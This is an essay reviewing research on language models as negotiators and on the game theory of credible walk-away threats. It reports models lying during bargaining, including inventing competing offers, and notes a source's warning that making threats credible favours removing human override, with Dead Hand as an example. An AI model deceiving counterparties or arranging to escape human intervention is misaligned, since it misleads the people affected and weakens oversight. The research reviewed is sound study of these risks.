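*PieArena* is a poor guide to how often language models accept bad deals, because Zhu and colleagues screened out models that did. They started with 326 models and tested whether each reliably walked away when no deal was possible. In a second test, the model had to reach an agreement no worse than its outside option. Thirteen models reached the final comparison. Good results from these models would show that some models can recognise a bad deal, but not how many of the original 326 can.

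### Bluffs, demands and pressure

Bergemann and colleagues include an example of a mild bluff. A seller with a minimum price of $900 for a laptop received an offer of $950 and replied, "I can't go that low". This was false, since selling at $950 would have made a $50 profit. The seller then asked for $1,150 and accepted $1,050, so its actions were still consistent with its refusal.

Some models in *LLM Rationalis?* bluffed more seriously by inventing an outside option. A seller that claims to have another offer of $1,100 and then accepts $1,050 has backed down from an implied threat, and the other side has reason to doubt that the $1,100 offer existed.

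Zhu and colleagues report large differences in how often models lie. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only in the single or low double digits for xAI's models. An overall lie rate doesn't separate false claims about alternatives from other falsehoods, so it can't show how often a model bluffs about leaving.

Abandoning a demand is much more common than breaking a threat, and it can be good bargaining. A high opening price is a threat only if the seller also says it will leave unless it gets that price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit on average, then gave up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its limit in each round, more than any other seller. With a limit of $900, it would open at about $2,740, then ask for roughly $1,730 and $1,270 in the next two rounds. It captured 77% of the gain in its deals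 and reached a deal in 95.6% of the feasible cases.

Messages can influence a model even when they don't affect the prices it faces. Zhang and colleagues repeated some negotiations with the program's messages removed. The program followed the same pricing rules, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each captured about 4 percentage points more of the gain in the deals they made.

The effect was larger with the version of the program that bargained hard and wrote pressuring messages. Removing its messages raised the captured share by 6.5 points for Claude and 6 points for Grok, although each estimate rests on only about 40 silent negotiations. The models didn't go past their limits noticeably more often under pressure, so the messages seem to have reduced their profits without causing losses. The messages applied general pressure, and Zhang and colleagues did not test explicit threats separately,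 but models might give ground to an empty threat in the same way.

Their benchmark can't show whether a model's own threats work, because the program responds only to the sequence of prices. A seller that writes "this is my final offer" gets the same response as one that politely asks for the same price.

### Training a model to leave

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train better negotiators, using two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. It then negotiated with GPT-4.1 and received rewards based on the results, a method called reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the trained models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

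| Result as a seller | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model took a loss against GPT-4.1 when no deal could benefit both | 4% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 8B model took a loss against o3-mini when no deal could benefit both | 4% | 0.25% | 6.5% |
| 14B model reached a deal with GPT-4.1 when one was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B model reached a deal with o3-mini when one was possible | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

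Imitation nearly eliminated the 8B model's bad deals, but reinforcement learning brought them back. Each percentage comes from 400 negotiations. Against o3-mini, the model had 16 losses before imitation, 1 after it, and 26 after reinforcement learning. The 14B model almost never took a loss at any stage, so it had little room to improve on this measure.

After imitation training, the 14B seller demanded more and lost over half of the deals it could have made. Its share of the gain in completed deals rose, but averaged no more than 68% in any price range. Even at 68%, a seller that completes 49% of the possible deals gets about 34% of the total available gain. Before training, it completed 97% of the possible deals with GPT-4.1 and got 39% of the gain in them, or 38% of the total. The training therefore reduced its earnings. It's unclear how often the seller ended the talks itself.

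Bergemann and colleagues attribute the return of bad deals to how they calculated the reward. A profitable deal earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on the model's share of the gain. Walking away and making a deal at a loss both earned 0. If the seller's limit is $1,100 and the buyer can pay at most $850, selling for $850 loses $250 but gets the same reward for the outcome as walking away.

The training method had the model attempt each negotiation eight times and reinforced the attempts that scored above the average. When a good deal was possible, attempts that closed it usually scored higher than attempts in which the model walked away, so the model learned to close deals. The outcome reward did not encourage it to walk away when no good deal was possible.

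The researchers propose explicitly penalizing deals beyond a model's limit, using more varied opponents, and training models to respect their limits before training them to seek larger gains. They haven't tested these changes. The penalty should help prevent bad deals, because a losing deal would then score worse than walking away.

Reinforcement learning with this reward would not teach a model to carry out a costly threat, with or without the new penalty. In the laptop example, suppose the seller's limit is $900 and the buyer would have paid up to $1,200. If the seller threatens to leave for anything under $1,100 and then accepts $1,050, it captures half of the gain and earns 0.5 points. Carrying out the threat would earn 0, so training would favour backing down.

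The existing reward encourages some consistency by deducting a quarter of a point when a model accepts an offer worse than one it rejected earlier. But this penalty ignores any threats in the messages, and it is too small to change the result in this example. If the seller had already turned down $1,080, accepting $1,050 would still earn 0.25 points more than leaving.

Better instructions can also make a model more selective. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revise the negotiating advice in GPT-5's prompt. GPT-5 earned points for its share of the gain when a deal was possible and for leaving when it wasn't. On new negotiations, its average score rose from 0.67 to 0.78, while the share that ended in a deal fell by about 7 percentage points. A deal was possible in two thirds of these negotiations, so GPT-5 gave up roughly one possible deal in ten, but it gained more from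 better terms in the remaining deals than it lost.

The revised prompt recommends firm language late in the negotiation, including the phrase "final offer". It also tells GPT-5 to make small concessions in the later rounds, and it has no rule about leaving if the other side ignores a final offer. A model that followed this advice could announce a final offer and then lower its price. The phrase can't have improved prices, because the program ignored what GPT-5 wrote.

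### Looking for broken threats in existing transcripts

None of the three studies reports how often a model makes a final offer and then accepts less. Researchers could find out without running new negotiations, because Zhu and colleagues have published more than 25,000 transcripts of negotiations between models. Both sides' outside options are known, so researchers can tell when walking away would have left a model worse off than accepting the deal.

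The count would have to allow for moves that don't exist in a one-shot game. Suppose a seller that can accept as little as $900 says it will leave unless it gets $1,100, and the buyer offers $1,050.

| What the seller does next | What happened to the threat |
|---|---|
| Leaves | carried out, at a cost of at least $150 |
| Accepts $1,050 | broken |
| Asks for $1,075 | broken, even if the talks later fail |
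| Repeats its demand for $1,100 | undecided until its next move |

A seller who repeats its demand until the buyer leaves has held its price, but it hasn't shown that it would have walked out. Counting every failed negotiation as a carried-out threat would credit the seller with the buyer's decision. In TERMS-Bench, this mistake would have made GLM-5.1 appear to walk away from possible deals, when in nearly all of those cases the program it was negotiating with left first.

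## Would it be rational to carry out a walk-away threat, and what could make one credible?

Suppose a responder announces that it will reject anything under 40 out of 100, and the proposer must choose between offering 40 and 10. Offering 40 earns the proposer 60, while offering 10 earns 90 if the responder backs down and nothing if it follows through. If *q* is the chance that the responder follows through, offering 10 earns 90(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 60 whenever *q* is above one third. So the threat can secure an offer of 40 even if the responder is more likely than not to back down. In the largest experiment, people carried out 43% of the threats that were defied. At that rate, offering 10 would earn the proposer about 51 on average.

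If the proposer offers 10 anyway, the threat has already failed, and refusing just costs the responder 10 points.

| Responder | Gets if the proposer gives in | Gets if the proposer offers 10 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a threat and means it | 40 | 0 |
| Makes the same threat as a bluff | 40 | 10 |

A responder who makes no threat gets 10. A sincere threat does better on average than no threat if the proposer gives in more than a quarter of the time. A bluff does at least as well as a sincere threat if proposers can't tell them apart. But a proposer who works this out has no reason to believe either kind of threat. To be believed, the responder needs a reason to refuse that still holds once the proposer has offered 10, or a way to give up the option of accepting.

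### Giving up the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that a bargainer's power over an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A responder who visibly hands the decision to a machine that rejects anything under 40 doesn't need courage or a bad temper to make the threat credible. An offer of 10 is certain to earn the proposer nothing, so even a selfish proposer offers 40.

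The proposer can use the same tactic. If it binds itself first to offering 10, a responder who is still free to choose will take the 10. If both bind themselves without seeing what the other has done, both end up with nothing. Schelling's tactic does not settle whether refusing is ever rational, since a bound responder has no decision left to make.

### Can it be rational to refuse when you still have the choice?

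The philosopher Gregory Kavka studied bargainers who cannot commit themselves in advance. His *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, where the threat will work only if the nation really intends to carry it out.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, posed a simpler version of the problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, the money arrives in the morning, and after that you are free not to drink. You can't plan to form the intention now and drop it later, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist.

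Kavka concludes that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. In his toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to actually drink it. A responder whose proposer can read its intentions is in a similar position. Intending to refuse an offer of 10 points would gain it 30 points, but actually refusing the offer would gain it nothing. If Kavka is right, a responder who cares only about points, and knows this about itself, cannot sincerely make the threat.

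In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that you should drink the toxin. He compares the whole course of action with what would have happened if you had made no commitment. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than having done neither.

A single threat fails the test. A responder who threatens and then refuses an offer of 10 gets 0, but would have had 10 without the threat. Refusing is therefore irrational, and a rational responder who sees this in advance can't make the threat sincerely. Unlike a promise, which has to be kept after it has worked, a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed. In the same article, Gauthier withdraws his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

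He makes an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Suppose our responder plays ten games, threatens every time, and eight proposers give in. If it refuses the offers of 10 in the other two games, it ends up with 320 points, compared with 100 if it had made no threats, so refusing as part of this policy passes the test.

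The policy can't cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy gains. If one of the ten games had a pie of 10,000, refusing a tenth of it would mean giving up 1,000 points, which would cancel the policy's benefit. The Indian villagers' behaviour at high stakes fits this limit, but anyone who weighs pride against money would do the same. Gauthier also suspects that threats would never be rational among fully rational people, because the sensible way to respond to a habitual threatener may be to adopt a policy of resisting threats.

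Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In one example, you share a desert island with someone who keeps trying to enslave you by threatening to set off a bomb. You train yourself to ignore all threats, and this once saves your life. Then, just after a rescue party lands on the beach, your neighbour has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. Parfit says Gauthier's view implies that you should keep the coconut and die, because the disposition has benefited you overall, and he finds this conclusion absurd.

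Gauthier holds that people who believe in keeping such commitments will do better in life. Parfit also objects that a useful belief can be false, and cites a dilemma from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. On the standard theory, an act is rational when it is expected to be best for the person acting. If that theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that believing Gauthier's theory would be rational by its standard.

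For a single anonymous game played only for points, Parfit has the better argument, because nothing that happened before the offer makes 0 points worth more than 10. But he agrees with Gauthier that people should acquire useful dispositions when they can, and they disagree only about whether to call the resulting acts rational. That disagreement matters less for a model than for a person, because a user who sets up a model to bargain decides how it will respond before any offer arrives. At that point, both philosophers would recommend making it refuse low offers, as long as proposers will know about it and are likely enough to give in.

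In people, emotions may make a walk-away threat credible. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger makes people punish bad treatment without weighing what they lose by it. Because anger is hard to fake, others expect the punishment and behave better. Refusals in the impunity game, which achieve nothing, fit this account. But anger can deter a low offer only if the proposer notices the responder's temper before making the offer, which is impossible in most anonymous experiments. The signal also has to be hard to fake, and a language model can write a furious message as easily as a polite one.

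### Refusing some of the time

A proposer who can predict how the responder will decide takes that into account when making an offer. Under functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the responder should therefore choose as if its choice also determined the prediction, instead of assuming that the choice comes too late to affect the offer.

*Ultimatum Game*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, applies this reasoning to a $10 game, under the broader name of logical decision theory. A responder who considers only what its choice will cause accepts $1. A responder who follows logical decision theory refuses anything below $9 if the proposer is selfish and can predict it perfectly, so the proposer offers $9. But if both players reason this way, each wants to be the one whose demand the other takes as fixed. According to the entry, no one has derived a formal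 solution to this problem.

It does report an informal proposal from Yudkowsky. The responder settles on a fair share, say 50 out of 100, and accepts any offer at or above it. It accepts lower offers only some of the time, just rarely enough that the proposer can't gain by making them. For an offer *x*, the chance of acceptance has to be below

50 / (100 − *x*)

For an offer of 20, the limit is 50/80, or 0.625. The proposer keeps 80 if the responder accepts, so if the responder accepts less often than that, the proposer earns less than 50 on average and would have done better to offer half. The calculation at the start of this section uses the same rule with 40 as the fair share, so the limit for an offer of 10 is 60/90, and the responder has to refuse more than a third of the time.

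The table compares Yudkowsky's limits with how often people accepted offers in an experiment that the entry cites, converted to a pie of 100.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's limit on acceptance | Responder's average at the limit | People's acceptance rate | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83% | 33 | 79% | 47 |
| 30 | 71% | 21 | 45% | 32 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 27% | 22 |
| 10 | 56% | 6 | 20% | 18 |

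People refuse low offers far more often than is needed to make those offers unprofitable. One reason, the entry suggests, may be that if some responders are pushovers, the others have to refuse more often to keep low offers unprofitable on average.

Refusing every offer below 50 would also deter low offers, but it would punish honest disagreement. If the responder thinks 50 is fair and the proposer thinks 49 is, the responder loses the whole deal over one point. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts 49 almost 98% of the time. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an earlier version of the principle: accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

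The rule depends on both players having some idea of a fair share, and Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes one. Half is an obvious choice when dividing 100 points, but less obvious when the two sides value a deal differently or have done different amounts of work for it.

The responder also loses points by following the rule when the proposer doesn't know about it. Refusing an offer of 20 in 37.5% of cases loses 7.5 points on average, without leading to better offers. Even a proposer who has heard of the rule would find it hard to check whether the responder follows it. If the real acceptance rate were 70%, offering 20 would be worthwhile, earning 56 points on average, but telling 70% from 62.5% takes well over a hundred observations. A proposer can also commit to offering 20 regardless of the responder's policy. Yudkowsky answers that giving in to stubborn proposers would reward stubbornness,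 but a proposer could make the same argument against giving in to responders.

It is more realistic to predict what software will do than what a person will do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with access to an agent's code can run it many times on different inputs before negotiating with it. A proposer who had the responder's model and prompt could test every possible offer on it and record the answers, as Bin Tareaf did with his twelve models. But the prompt is usually private, and a single line in it can change which offers the model accepts.

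### Instructions and training

The easiest step for a user is to write "refuse anything under 40" in the prompt, but models don't follow such rules reliably, as Claude Haiku 4.5's poker and GPT-4.1's loss-making sales showed. Even if a model obeyed perfectly, the instruction wouldn't make its threat more credible to a proposer who can't see it. If the user shows the proposer the prompt, the proposer still has only the user's word that the model is using it.

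Training can build the refusal into the model, but training that rewards a model only for its share of the gains teaches it to back down. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* compares the effects of training and instructions on models that receive threats rather than make them.

A surrogate goal is an extra aim that gives people who make threats something harmless to target. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking your business unless you leave a market. If your agent objects just as strongly to the rival burning $100, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work, but if your agent refuses and the rival carries it out, you lose nothing.

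The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an overpriced listing in its directory. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers changed the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour, so the final results don't show how often models give in without those changes.

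Simply telling the model about the surrogate goal worked much worse than the alternatives. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples gave the closest match between the two kinds of threat, and a three-step procedure did almost as well. The procedure used separate conversations to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation, so the model making the decision was never told that the real threat was harmless.

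The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. A plain instruction changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned first and by more than 10% when it didn't.

The study used models as old as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, the results suggest that a user who wants a model to respond dependably to one kind of situation should train it to do so or build the response into the surrounding software.

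A surrogate goal could also make failed walk-away threats less wasteful. Suppose the responder threatens to accept 10 points and then destroy them, instead of refusing. Carrying out either threat leaves the responder with 0, but the proposer keeps 90 if the responder destroys its own 10. For this to work, the proposer's agent has to give in to this threat as readily as to a threat of refusal, and the responder has to believe that it will. The proposer's surrogate goal then has to be credible, rather than the responder's threat.

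### Records, contracts and programs

A public record of refusals is better evidence than a message, because the responder gave something up with each refusal of a nonzero offer. In the example game, refusing 10 is worthwhile if it adds more than 1/3 to the probability of being offered 40 instead of 10 in the next game. With ten more games, adding more than 1/30 in each would be enough.

Hammond and colleagues propose giving each AI agent a unique identifier, so that others could look up how it had behaved. They note that an agent could use such a system to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape later punishment. Payne's war game showed that models take records into account, but GPT-5.2's record did not predict its behavior well once it faced a deadline. A user can also quickly replace the model or rewrite the prompt, so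 a record is informative only if it shows which model and prompt produced each refusal.

A contract can reduce the value of accepting a low offer. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself in a way that is impossible or costly to reverse. Suppose the user signs an agreement to pay a 40-point penalty whenever their model accepts less than 40. Refusing is then better than accepting any offer below 40. Kavka's billionaire bans such arrangements, including a pledge to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin, but a user bargaining through a model isn't under that ban.

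The user and the penalty's recipient can renegotiate the contract. If the user refuses an offer of 10, the recipient gets nothing. The user could instead offer the recipient 5 points to cancel the contract and then accept the 10, which would leave both better off. A proposer who foresees this won't believe the threat unless the recipient can't or won't cancel.

A program can take the decision away from the model. For example, a few lines of code could reject every offer below 40 before the model reads it. In experiments with a binding minimum, the rules already do this, but the proposer usually doesn't learn the minimum before making an offer, so it can't deter low offers. To deter them, the program must be open to inspection and impossible for the user to switch off. Hammond and colleagues report that agents that establish trust by reading each other's code have yet to find practical applications,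 so the case for such programs rests mostly on theory.

They also warn that a threat may be believable only to the extent that no person can step in, which gives users a reason to remove themselves from the decision. They give two military examples. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, after operators who had a minute to override it trusted its output.

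The stakes in bargaining are usually lower, but a fixed limit can also be wrong. If the other side can offer at most 35, a program that insists on 40 will never reach a deal. Yudkowsky's rule would lose fewer of these deals. With 40 as the fair share, the program could accept 35 just under 60/65 of the time, or about 92%, and proposers who could offer more would still have no reason to offer less.

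### How people judge a refusal made on someone's behalf

A user who can still intervene might overrule a model's refusal out of embarrassment if other people think it is wrong for a machine to turn down an offer on someone's behalf. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* tested for such a norm in two experiments with 2,658 people. In the second, 1,505 Americans rated how socially appropriate it was to reject each possible split in an ultimatum game. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of.

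Overall, participants did not rate a model's refusal on a person's behalf significantly differently from the person's own refusal. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest gap was about 0.11, for an offer of nothing, and no gap was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. People may see some difference, but it is probably small. Disapproval of machines therefore seems unlikely to give users much reason to overrule a model's refusal. The study did not test whether people would believe a model's threat to refuse.

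Participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from the model than the same offer from a person. The difference was reliable only for offers of 6 or more out of 10, which people almost never refuse.
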